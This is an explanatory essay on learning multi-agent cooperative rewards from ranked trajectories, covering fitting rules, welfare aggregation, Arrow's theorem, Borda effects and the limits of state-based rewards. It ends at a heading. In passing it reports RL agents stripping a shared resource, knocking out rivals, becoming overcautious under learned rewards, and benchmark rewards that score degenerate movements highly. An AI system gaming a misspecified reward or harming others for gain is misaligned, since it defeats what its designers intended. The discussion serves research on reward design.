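# Learning cooperative rewards from ranked behaviour: when rankings capture cooperative value and when they mislead

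## How a reward is learned from ranked behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings in more total reward. The rule that turns events into rewards is hard to write for a group of agents that should cooperate. Reward learning from rankings instead learns this rule from comparisons. A human or automatic judge compares recordings of the group's behaviour and decides which are better. An algorithm then fits a reward rule to those decisions, and the agents train on the fitted rule.

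### A shared orchard

In *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) tried the method on a simulated orchard with two agents on an eight-by-eight grid and 16 apples in the middle. Eaten apples can grow back, and they do so faster when more apples are left. Once the agents have eaten the last apple, none grow back.

The orchard is a simplified version of Commons Harvest, one of the test worlds for groups of learning agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). In Commons Harvest, an eaten apple regrows at each step with probability 0.025 if there are three or more apples nearby, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one and 0 if there are none. The average wait for an apple is therefore 40 steps with three apples nearby and 1,000 with one.

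A lone agent has no reason to eat the last apple until just before the run ends, but when there are two agents, each has a reason to eat it sooner because the other may take it first. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) reports the same dilemma in an earlier and larger version of the game, where agents earned reward only for their own apples. The agents got better at finding apples for about 900 rounds, then began to strip the map so quickly that, at the low point, they collected less than half of what they had collected when moving at random. The harvest later recovered, less through restraint than because the agents learned to use a beam that removed another player for 25 steps, which left fewer of them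 harvesting at any one time.

A few terms are easiest to fix in the orchard. A state is the whole situation at one moment: where the two agents stand and which apples are on the tree. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and joint actions (what both agents did at each step) in one run. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing its next action, usually as a set of probabilities. The rewards below are state-based: a function $r(s)$ gives a number to each state $s$, and the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum

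$$R(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau} r(s).$$

Training changes the policies to increase the expected total reward. Cooperative value is how good a joint behaviour is for the group, whatever measure is later used to represent it, and is distinct from that reward.

### Why designers rank instead of writing a reward

The obvious reward for the orchard gives an agent one point for each apple it eats. This is easy to write, but it can lead to the collapse that Perolat and colleagues saw. A designer who wants cooperation can add terms that reward agents for leaving apples on the tree, splitting them evenly, and keeping out of each other's way. But each term needs a weight, and people are bad at choosing weights.

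Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward for a toy task in which an agent on a small grid must drink before it can eat. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward was clearly not what the expert wanted. This was partly because experts scored each step by how good it looked on its own. The learning algorithm adds up the scores, so a small bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly may outweigh the actual goal.

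Rankings can help even when a person writes the reward by hand. In a study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. All of them could see the totals their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings. Six also saw a running score for how well those totals agreed with an expert's ranking of the pairs. Landers trained on these six practitioners' rewards reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups are tiny, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference in effort is clearer, as participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

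Rewards are harder to specify for groups of agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, study teams of language models that write, code and plan together. They point out that complete and accurate measures of such teamwork are often missing and hard to combine. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, add that comparing two behaviours is often more intuitive than scoring either one.

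Letting a language model write the reward is now a serious alternative. The model writes reward code, then revises it based on how agents trained on it behave. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, reports that the results typically far surpass human-written rewards. The process still needs a measure of success, which can be poor. On a simulated humanoid, for example, the benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling gave high scores to scripted movements such as hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place. Some of these systems also use ranking. One of them, CARD, screens each new reward by checking whether it ranks successful trajectories above failed ones.

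### From recordings to trained agents

The method has four steps: collect trajectories, rank them, fit a reward to the rankings, and train on that reward. The trajectories need not show good behaviour. Older methods of inferring a reward from behaviour assumed a near-expert demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, where their algorithm T-REX learned from ranked poor attempts. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues went further and recorded 500 runs of agents moving at random, each 1,000 steps long, with a sudden loss of apples halfway through.

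Trajectories can be ranked by any method, such as pairwise choices or marks on a scale. The ranking criterion is the rule, score or judge that decides which of two trajectories is better. The orchard study used a resilience score, which compares the group's welfare after the loss of apples with its welfare in an undisturbed run. Ranking 500 runs produces up to 124,750 ordered pairs.

Each run already has a score, but that score covers the whole run and does not show which states made it good. A fitted reward gives the agents a number at every step. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried three forms of reward: a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and a neural network.

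In the last step, the learned reward either replaces the hand-written one or is added to it, as in the hybrid version of the orchard study, where each agent gets the shared learned reward plus points for its own apples. Liu and colleagues repeat the whole sequence, collecting new comparisons as their teams improve, because early recordings may contain hardly any cooperation to learn from.

### Two rules for fitting the reward

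Write $A \succ B$ for "trajectory $A$ ranks above trajectory $B$". The Bradley–Terry rule treats each comparison as a matter of chance, with odds that depend only on the difference in total reward:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

If behaviours A and B have equal total reward, each is equally likely to be ranked higher. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being ranked higher, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting chooses the reward that makes the observed ranking most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of $-\log P(A\succ B)$ over all pairs in which A is ranked above B. A pair adds about 0.05 to this sum if the higher-ranked behaviour leads by 3, and about 3.05 if the lower-ranked one does.

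The margin rule does without probabilities. It asks the better trajectory to lead by at least a set amount $\delta$ and charges for any shortfall:

$$\sum_{A\succ B}\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-(R(A)-R(B))\bigr).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the higher-ranked run's reward exceeds the other's by at least the margin $\delta$. In the orchard study, $\delta$ was either 1 for every pair or the difference between the two runs' resilience scores. The second choice makes the fit use the size of that difference as well as the order of the runs. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, both rules give a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one.

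### A fit by hand

This example uses three invented orchard runs, with only four states from each to keep the sums short. The only feature, $x(s)$, is the share of the 16 apples still on the tree, and the reward is $r(s)=w\,x(s)$, where $w$ is the one weight to find. The criterion is the total number of apples the two agents eat.

| Run | Apples on the tree in the four states | Sum of $x$ | Apples eaten by both |
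|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 12, 12, 8 | 3 | 40 |
| B | 16, 8, 4, 4 | 2 | 24 |
| C | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 16 |

The ranking is $A\succ B\succ C$, and the total rewards are $3w$, $2w$ and $w$. A therefore leads B by $w$, B leads C by $w$, and A leads C by $2w$.

Under the margin rule with $\delta=1$, the loss is 3 at $w=0$, falls to 1 at $w=0.5$, and reaches 0 at $w=1$ and stays there. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the loss is 2.08 at $w=0$, 0.75 at $w=1$ and 0.27 at $w=2$, and it keeps falling as $w$ grows. Because all three pairs point the same way, a larger weight always makes the rankings a little more probable, so a designer has to cap the weight or penalise its size.

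Adding a constant to every state's reward would change nothing here, since all three totals would rise by the same amount. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons reveal only differences between totals, and that shifting all the totals equally does not change which policy is best.

Both learned rules reward a full tree, which fits the three runs, but agents trained on this reward alone would earn the most by never eating. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues found that some of their learned rewards did produce overcautious agents, and they settled on a hybrid reward.

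### What "naturally ranked" takes for granted

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues justify learning from comparisons on the grounds that it suits their setting, where behaviours "can be naturally ranked". This claim depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

One assumption is that joint behaviours can be ranked at all. Perolat and colleagues thought that no single number could adequately track their agents, so they reported four: the total harvest of apples, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the run they were still collecting, and how peaceful they were, meaning how rarely they knocked each other out. Late in training, the harvest was back to its original level, but the agents were no longer peaceful. Whether they were doing better or worse than the unskilled but peaceful agents at the start depends on how peace is weighed against apples. For their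 own method, Mu and colleagues explicitly assume that a judge has a definite answer for every pair of equally long segments of behaviour (indifference counts as an answer). They also assume that the answers are transitive, so that a judge who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, relax this by letting the judge call two trajectories incomparable.

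The criterion's ranking must also match the ranking by cooperative value. Any computed score will put a set of recordings in order, apart from ties, so getting a ranking is no evidence that it is the right one.

Errors in the ranking must also not grow into large errors in the learned reward. Mu and colleagues doubt that people can judge a whole team at once without frequent mistakes, so they give each agent its own judge. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward fitted to few or noisy comparisons can be badly wrong, which harms the training that uses it. They also worry about coverage, the extent to which the ranked trajectories include the situations that trained agents will later reach. In the hand fit, the untouched tree is one such situation, and none of the three runs stays there.

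### Ranking noise and criterion error

A ranking can be wrong in two ways, which need different remedies. One is ranking noise, where some pairs are ordered differently from how the criterion would order them if applied without mistakes. Suppose the criterion is still apples eaten, and a judge miscounts and puts run C, with 16, above run B, with 24. Refitting by the Bradley–Terry rule gives a definite weight, about 0.76, because the wrong pair lowers the weight while the other two raise it. Under the margin rule, any weight from 0.5 to 1 fits equally well. The weight is still positive and A still ranks first, but with less confidence, as the fitted chance that A beats B is 68%.

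If such slips are scattered and in the minority, more comparisons will tend to outweigh them. But they may not be spread evenly, and Muslimani and colleagues expect more of them where two trajectories look alike. Some noise comes from the method rather than the judge. Brown and colleagues cut their recordings into short pieces and gave each piece the rank of its whole run, so a dull stretch of a good run may rank above the best stretch of a bad one.

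Criterion error is a difference between the ranking by the criterion and the ranking by cooperative value. Suppose we add a fourth run, D, in which both agents stand still and all 16 apples stay on the tree, so that its sum of $x$ is 4, and we change the criterion to the number of apples left at the end. A careful judge now ranks D first, ahead of A, even though neither agent in D has eaten anything, and ten other careful judges would do the same.

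The designer can't detect this problem from the fit either. Under the old criterion, D would rank last and no value of $w$ could satisfy all six pairs, so the designer would see that something was missing from the reward. When behaviours are ranked by the number of apples left, $w=1$ satisfies all six pairs and the margin rule gives a loss of zero.

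## Theory: whether joint behaviours have a single order

If both harvesters eat more apples in one orchard run than in another, the first run is better for the group on almost any view of fairness. Economists say that one outcome Pareto dominates another if at least one agent does better in it and none does worse. This principle leaves many pairs of runs unordered. As Sen explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), it cannot settle questions of distribution, because those involve conflicts of interest.

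In three example runs, two agents eat (10, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 3.5) apples per 100 steps. The first agent does best at (10, 2) and the second at (5, 5), and none of the runs dominates another. Adding agents makes dominance rarer. If harvests were independent random numbers, one of two runs would dominate the other half the time with two agents, a quarter of the time with three, and once in 2,048 pairs with twelve. Dominance should be more common than that in a shared orchard, where harvests are not independent because an early collapse hurts every agent. But when agents compete for the same apples, dominance usually doesn't determine which run ranks higher.

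### Three welfare rules

A welfare rule fills the gap by turning the agents' separate results into one number. If $h_i$ is the harvest of agent $i$, the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules are

$$W_{\text{util}}=\sum_i h_i,\qquad W_{\text{egal}}=\min_i h_i,\qquad W_{\text{Nash}}=\prod_i h_i.$$

| Harvests | Sum (utilitarian) | Minimum (egalitarian) | Product (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | **12** | 2 | 20 |
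| (5, 5) | 10 | **5** | 25 |
| (8, 3.5) | 11.5 | 3.5 | **28** |

Each rule ranks a different joint behaviour first. The sum is the same however the agents divide a given harvest. The minimum depends only on how much the worse-off agent gets. The product depends on proportional changes. Going from (8, 3.5) to (10, 2) gives the first agent 25% more but the second 43% less, so the product falls.

Ranking the three runs by sum gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by minimum. A reward fitted to the first ranking would therefore favour the runs that a reward fitted to the second should discourage.

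### Four measures for a shared resource

The four measures that Perolat and colleagues reported have simple formulas. For $N$ agents in a run of $T$ steps, let $R^i$ be agent $i$'s total reward, $t^i$ the average time at which it collects a reward, and $q^i$ the number of steps it spends knocked out of the game. Leaving out the averaging over repeated runs, their definitions are

$$U=\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T},\qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i},$$

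$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i,\qquad P=N-\frac{\sum_i q^i}{T}.$$

$U$ is efficiency, $E$ is equality, $S$ is sustainability and $P$ is peace. Equality is 1 when all agents collect the same amount, as in (5, 5). It is 0.67 for (10, 2) and 0.80 for (8, 3.5).

Equality is also 1 for (1, 1), even though both agents are better off at (10, 2), so a ranking by equality alone can contradict Pareto dominance. A ranking by sustainability or peace can too. Two agents who each eat a single apple at step 900 have a sustainability of 900, while two who eat steadily through a 1,000-step run have about 500. Two agents who never move have perfect peace. Of the four measures, only efficiency always agrees with Pareto dominance. The others help describe a run, but they need to be combined with some measure of how much the agents get.

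These conflicts also appear in trained agents. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the knockout beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the others generally stripped the rest of the map. When all agents had the beam, maps with walled regions and a single entrance produced more inequality, because an agent that learned early to keep others out could take most of the apples.

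A further analysis compared groups with different numbers of beam users. Late in training, the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use the beam and the rest did. But beam users always collected more than the others, so even the group with the highest average shared its harvest unequally.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A majority vote among the measures may not produce a single order. Suppose efficiency ranks three runs X, Y, Z from best to worst, equality ranks them Y, Z, X, and sustainability ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three measures rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X, so the majority preference is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, with voters in place of measures.

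The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns procedures that take each person's ranking of at least three options and return one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions that Arrow placed on such a procedure:

- It must handle every possible combination of individual rankings.
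- It must always return an ordering, never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree.
- The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences may always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure can meet all five conditions for every possible combination of individual rankings. A particular set of trajectories may still have a sensible order. If all the individual rankings are similar, for example, a majority vote may work well. The conditions are also open to dispute, and Arrow himself called them "value judgments".

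Another limit of the theorem matters more for the orchard. Arrow's procedures receive only rankings, without information about how strongly anyone prefers one option or how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts Sen's opposing argument that a planner may be justified in using welfare measurements that are comparable between people. According to the Nobel Prize press release on his award, Sen showed how assumptions about comparability affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists.

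A simulator counts each agent's apples, so the designer can decide that an apple is worth the same to both agents. The sum, the minimum and the product can then all be used to order joint behaviours, and Arrow's theorem does not rule them out. But Sen's work does not establish which one to use, and the choice depends on what the designer has assumed about the agents.

Suppose an apple is worth three times as much to the second agent. The values of the three runs become (10, 6), (5, 15) and (8, 10.5). The (5, 5) run now has the highest sum, and the (8, 3.5) run has the highest minimum. The order by product stays the same, because tripling one agent's values triples every product. But the product does depend on the zero point. If the second agent starts with five apples, the original harvests become (10, 7), (5, 10) and (8, 8.5), and the (10, 2) run now has the highest product. The order by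 sum stays the same, because every sum rises by five.

### Agents with unequal abilities

Comparing apples directly is harder to defend when the agents differ. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the record serves six years and the other serves one. If the prisoner with the record betrays a cooperating partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three. The betrayer still has the longer sentence, so someone judging by sentences alone could mistake the betrayer for the more cooperative prisoner.

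Their remedy is to place each agent's result within its own range:

$$\tilde e_i=\frac{e_i-e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min}}.$$

After this rescaling, mutual cooperation gives both prisoners 0.67, and the betrayal gives 1 to the betrayer and 0 to the partner.

Demir and colleagues tested the idea in Harvest, a ten-agent apple game in which five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. One existing method, inequity aversion, lowers an agent's reward when its recent earnings differ from those of others. When applied to raw earnings, it penalised the low earners so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Another method rewarded agents for keeping their earnings in a target proportion to everyone else's. Under this method, the low earners targeted the high earners with the knockout beam, which narrowed the earnings gap.

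The revised versions of both methods raised harvests, made them more sustainable, and removed the difference between the two groups in how often agents were out of the game. Besides rescaling, the revisions allowed agents with more influence to receive stronger social incentives and had each agent rely on local information about the others. The original methods' failures are therefore stronger evidence against comparing raw earnings than the improvements are for this particular rescaling.

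In the two-agent orchard, suppose one agent can collect up to 16 apples and a slower one up to 8. With harvests of (8, 4), each agent collects half its maximum. To reach (6, 6), the faster agent would have to hold back more than the slower one. A judge who ranks (6, 6) first because it is equal may be rewarding a run in which the faster agent did nearly all the cooperating.

But rescaling is itself a value judgment. Sen objects to the utilitarian rule because it would give less income to a person whose handicap makes it harder to turn income into well-being. Calling (8, 4) fair because the slower agent could never have collected much is open to a similar objection. The formula also has a practical weakness, because Demir and colleagues take an agent's range from what it has achieved so far in the run. An agent that others have kept away from the apples from the start will therefore have a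 low maximum and may appear to be doing well.

### Several raters and the Borda count

So far the designer has had data on harvests, but human raters usually provide only choices between pairs of behaviours. These choices contain much less information and bring back the setting of Arrow's theorem. If the raters care about different things, fitting one reward to all their choices combines their aims in a way that the designer may not have intended.

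Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this combination is. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was and which aim the rater had in mind. They proved that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit orders the options by their Borda count, a voting rule. In an election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. In preference learning, the equivalent score is an option's average chance of winning a comparison against the others.

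Suppose five raters compare three runs with harvests A = (10, 2), B = (6, 5) and C = (4, 3). Three raters rank the runs by total harvest, in the order A, B, C. The other two rank them by the worse-off agent's harvest, in the order B, C, A.

| Run | Points from three raters | Points from two raters | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A majority prefers A to B, by three to two, and A also beats C. But B wins the Borda count.

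The reason is visible in the equations for the fit. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. At the best fit, each option satisfies

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

The left-hand side is the option's predicted number of wins, and the right-hand side is its observed number. An option with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the fitted rewards are in the same order as the observed wins. With C's reward set to 0, fitting the five raters' choices gives A a reward of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The fitted chance that A beats B is therefore 42%, although 60% of the raters chose A over B.

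Both agents do better in B than in C, so no rater would ever choose C over B. Yet if the designer removed C from the recordings, A would win instead of B. The Borda count breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, so the order of two good runs can depend on which poor runs the designer happened to record. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the three who prefer A reported the ranking A, C, B, A would win with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B.

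A designer might still prefer B, which yields one fewer apple in total but more than doubles the worse-off agent's harvest. The Borda count selected this compromise without any information about the harvests, though, and in other cases it can miss a large benefit to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant would gain far more from reading about it than the others would lose, but each choice between two answers counts as one vote, however much the user gains or loses.

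The learned reward ranks options by average benefit if the differences between raters behave like random noise with the same distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, without such a condition, no deterministic method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so adding raters of the same kind would not help.

They also showed how to detect the problem, using a dataset in which people had judged half of a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer to 25.1% of prompts designed to trick the chatbot, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness half. They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards, which is wide where the raters' aims conflict. Scoring answers by the low end of that range reduced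 the rate to 13.4% in the best case. A similar model could show which trajectories' ranks depend on the mix of raters.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward that can take any value for any option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions another difference from elections, raised by Dai and Fleisig: the options come from a vast space instead of a short ballot, and they change as the trained system changes.

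### When the reward has a limited form

A learned reward for the orchard is built from features of the states, so it cannot give every run an arbitrary value. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of features, like two of the three forms in the orchard study. They proved that such a reward, when fitted by the Bradley–Terry rule or by the margin rule with a fixed margin, can rank one option above another even when every rater prefers the second. The fitted reward can also contradict a consistent majority ranking that some weighted sum would reproduce exactly. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that correcting it does not change the result.

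Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure using a small example with a single rater in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In orchard terms, each run has two features, harvest and evenness, measured relative to a baseline run at (0, 0). The rater gives evenness twice the weight of harvest. A second run, at (1, 0), has a much larger harvest. A third, at (−0.1, 0.1), has a slightly smaller harvest and is slightly more even. The rater ranks the run with the large harvest first, the slightly more even run second and the baseline last.

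Fitting the two weights by the Bradley–Terry rule, with their squares constrained to add up to 1, puts almost all the weight on harvest and only about 0.05 on evenness. The slightly more even run then gets a reward of about −0.09, which is below the baseline, even though the rater clearly preferred that run. This happens because two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in harvest, and widening the reward gaps in those two improves the fit more than getting the small difference in the third right.

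With several raters, no explicit cap on the weights is necessary. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large difference in reward whichever behaviour it favours, so their disagreement limits the weights much as a cap would.

A more flexible reward does not necessarily solve this, because Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of a fixed size. Changing the data is more promising. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences are equally large, a weighted sum fitted to at least two raters with distinct priorities always respects unanimity. Real recordings will rarely be this balanced, but a designer can rescale the differences and collect more comparisons of the underrepresented kinds.

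A learned reward can go against majority preferences even when the data are perfectly balanced. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51% of raters have one set of priorities and 49% another, strict majority rule follows the first set entirely, and switches to the second if a few raters change sides. A compromise between the two may be better.

Other methods enforce both properties directly. Ge and colleagues order options by how many others each one beats in majority votes, but allow only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect unanimity. Their guarantee assumes that a weighted sum can also reproduce each rater's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by allowing a small correction to each option's reward. These corrections cannot carry over to new options, so they also designed a version that reduces the errors of the weighted sum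 itself. On a real dataset, this version had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

These results also apply to a designer working alone. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. In the orchard, the voters could be efficiency and equality. A designer who ranks some pairs by efficiency and others by equality has combined the two principles without choosing a rule for doing so.

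### Choosing a rule and stating it

Rankings can still identify a collapse. Suppose the agents strip the tree early and end up with (2, 1). Each of the three earlier runs dominates this one, so the sum, the minimum and the product all rank it last. Equality and peace may not detect the collapse, since agents can starve equally and peacefully. But any rule that counts what each agent gets will rank a collapse below a run in which everyone eats more. If the main purpose of training is to avoid collapse, the disagreements between welfare rules may matter little.

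The rules also agree on some pairs that dominance does not order. Neither (9, 6) nor (5, 7) dominates the other, but (9, 6) has the larger sum, minimum and product. A cautious designer could rank only the pairs on which all the chosen rules agree, much as Drago and colleagues let a judge call two trajectories incomparable. Both fitting rules work on an incomplete set of pairs, but the fitted reward will still give every run a total. It will therefore order the omitted pairs too, even though nobody chose that order.

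The alternative is to pick one welfare rule and apply it throughout. The orchard study in effect did this when it combined its welfare indicators with a harmonic mean, which gives low values extra influence. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out, every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for collective decisions, so leaving the rule unstated does not avoid the choice. A designer who states that the group's welfare is the product of its harvests has a complete ranking and contradicts no theorem. Anyone who prefers another rule can recompute the ranking and see which outcomes change order. For the harvests (10, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 3.5), replacing the product with the minimum reverses the order of one pair of outcomes, and replacing it with the sum reverses two.

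## Theory: what a learned reward can and cannot recover from a ranking

Even if the designer ranks every recorded run correctly by a chosen welfare rule, the agents still train on a state-based reward, and there may be no such reward that reproduces the ranking. In other cases, many rewards reproduce it equally well, but agents trained on different ones behave differently.

### A contradiction in taking turns

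Suppose the orchard has one ripe apple at each of two steps, so exactly one agent harvests each time. Let $x$ stand for "agent 1 harvests" and $y$ for "agent 2 harvests", and suppose the current state shows which of these has just happened. The possible runs are $xy$ and $yx$, in which each agent gets one apple, and $xx$ and $yy$, in which one agent gets both. The minimum and the product of the two agents' harvests are both 1 for $xy$ and $yx$ and 0 for $xx$ and $yy$. A designer who ranks runs by either measure therefore places $xy$ and $yx$ above $xx$ and $yy$.

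A reward that adds up over the run would have to satisfy

$$xy\succ xx:\quad r(x)+r(y)>r(x)+r(x)\ \Rightarrow\ r(y)>r(x),$$

$$yx\succ yy:\quad r(y)+r(x)>r(y)+r(y)\ \Rightarrow\ r(x)>r(y).$$

No two reward values can satisfy both comparisons. Under the ranking, the value of a harvest depends on who harvested before, but a state-based reward gives it the same value every time. Using a neural network doesn't help, because the contradiction holds for any function of the current state. Adding a clock to the state doesn't help either. Each comparison is between runs with the same first step, so the first-step rewards cancel and the same contradiction applies to the second-step rewards.

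The two fitting rules give different results when fitted to all four comparisons between a shared and an unshared run. The Bradley–Terry rule sets $r(x)=r(y)$, which gives each run in a comparison a 50% chance of being ranked higher. The margin rule with $\delta=1$ has the same loss, 4, for any difference between $r(x)$ and $r(y)$ from −1 to 1, so it may return a reward under which agent 1 should take every apple.

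A designer who checks the fit will notice that something is wrong if the recordings contain enough of the runs. If the recordings contain only $xx$ and $xy$, any reward with $r(y)>r(x)$ fits perfectly. Such a reward is highest for $yy$, in which agent 1 gets nothing.

The problem affects only some criteria. The sum of the harvests gives all four runs the same value, which $r(x)=r(y)$ reproduces. Of the four measures that Perolat and colleagues reported, a state-based reward can express efficiency and peace, which count apples and knocked-out agents step by step. It can't in general express equality, which depends on each agent's total. It can't express sustainability either, even with a clock in the state, because an apple at step 500 raises an agent's average collection time if its other apples came earlier and lowers it if they came later.

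### Adding memory to the state

The contradiction disappears if the state includes the running totals of apples each agent has eaten, $(n_1,n_2)$. Suppose the reward is $-|n_1-n_2|$. The run $xy$ passes through (1, 0) and (1, 1), for a total of −1. The run $xx$ passes through (1, 0) and (2, 0), for a total of −3. By symmetry, $yx$ also gets −1 and $yy$ gets −3, so the totals put the runs in the required order.

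Including each agent's total in the state makes the set of states much larger. If each agent can eat up to 100 apples, two agents have 10,201 possible pairs of totals for every arrangement of agents and apples, and ten agents have about $10^{20}$ combinations. The recordings then have to cover far more situations, and the agents also need to observe the totals, because otherwise they cannot tell whose turn it is.

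A smaller memory may be enough for a particular task, as remembering only who harvested last is enough to reward strict alternation. But suppose the designer ranks four-step runs by the product of the two agents' harvests, so that $xxyy$ beats $xxxy$ and $yyxx$ beats $yyyx$. If the reward depends only on the last two harvesters, the first comparison requires two harvests in a row by agent 2 to earn more than two in a row by agent 1. The second requires the opposite, so no such reward can satisfy both.

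The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on the complete history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that if a judge's preferences give each history $h$ a value $u(h)$, a suitable reward for the next event $t$ is the change in value, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. In the two-step orchard, the first harvest earns nothing and the second earns 1 if the other agent does it. In general, though, such a reward depends on everything that has happened. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards of this kind are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

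### Checking whether a suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues studied the general problem using a "trajectory ordering", which ranks runs of equal length from one starting state and may leave some pairs unordered. A reward realises the ordering if the runs' total rewards, with later steps discounted if necessary, are in the same order. They proved that for some environments and orderings, no reward based only on the current state and action does this. Their proof uses an example with the same form as turn-taking, where the good runs use each of two actions exactly once. No such reward realises the ordering in this example, even if the discount or the way actions lead to new states is changed.

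They also gave an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. It treats the reward for each state and action as an unknown number and solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with linear constraints:

$$\text{maximise } \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(A)-R(B)\ge\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pair } A\succ B.$$

If the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is positive, the algorithm returns the reward that achieves it; otherwise it reports that no reward achieves a positive $\varepsilon$. The rewards need a cap, since otherwise multiplying them all by a large number would raise $\varepsilon$ without limit. For turn-taking, the constraints include $r(y)-r(x)\ge\varepsilon$ and $r(x)-r(y)\ge\varepsilon$. Adding them gives $0\ge 2\varepsilon$, so no positive $\varepsilon$ is possible.

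The test's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so a designer could run it before training anything. A positive answer covers only the pairs in the data, as the example with just $xx$ and $xy$ shows. A single wrong comparison can produce a negative answer by making an otherwise consistent ranking impossible to satisfy. The margin rule would still return a reward in that case.

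It is unknown how often rankings of cooperation fail the test. Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, where each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results may not tell us how often rankings of cooperation fail, because useful tasks are not random and the study used sets of policies rather than rankings of runs. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. A designer who wants one reward for orchards with fast and slow regrowth may therefore fail even if a suitable reward exists for each orchard separately.

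### Exact conditions and other kinds of objective

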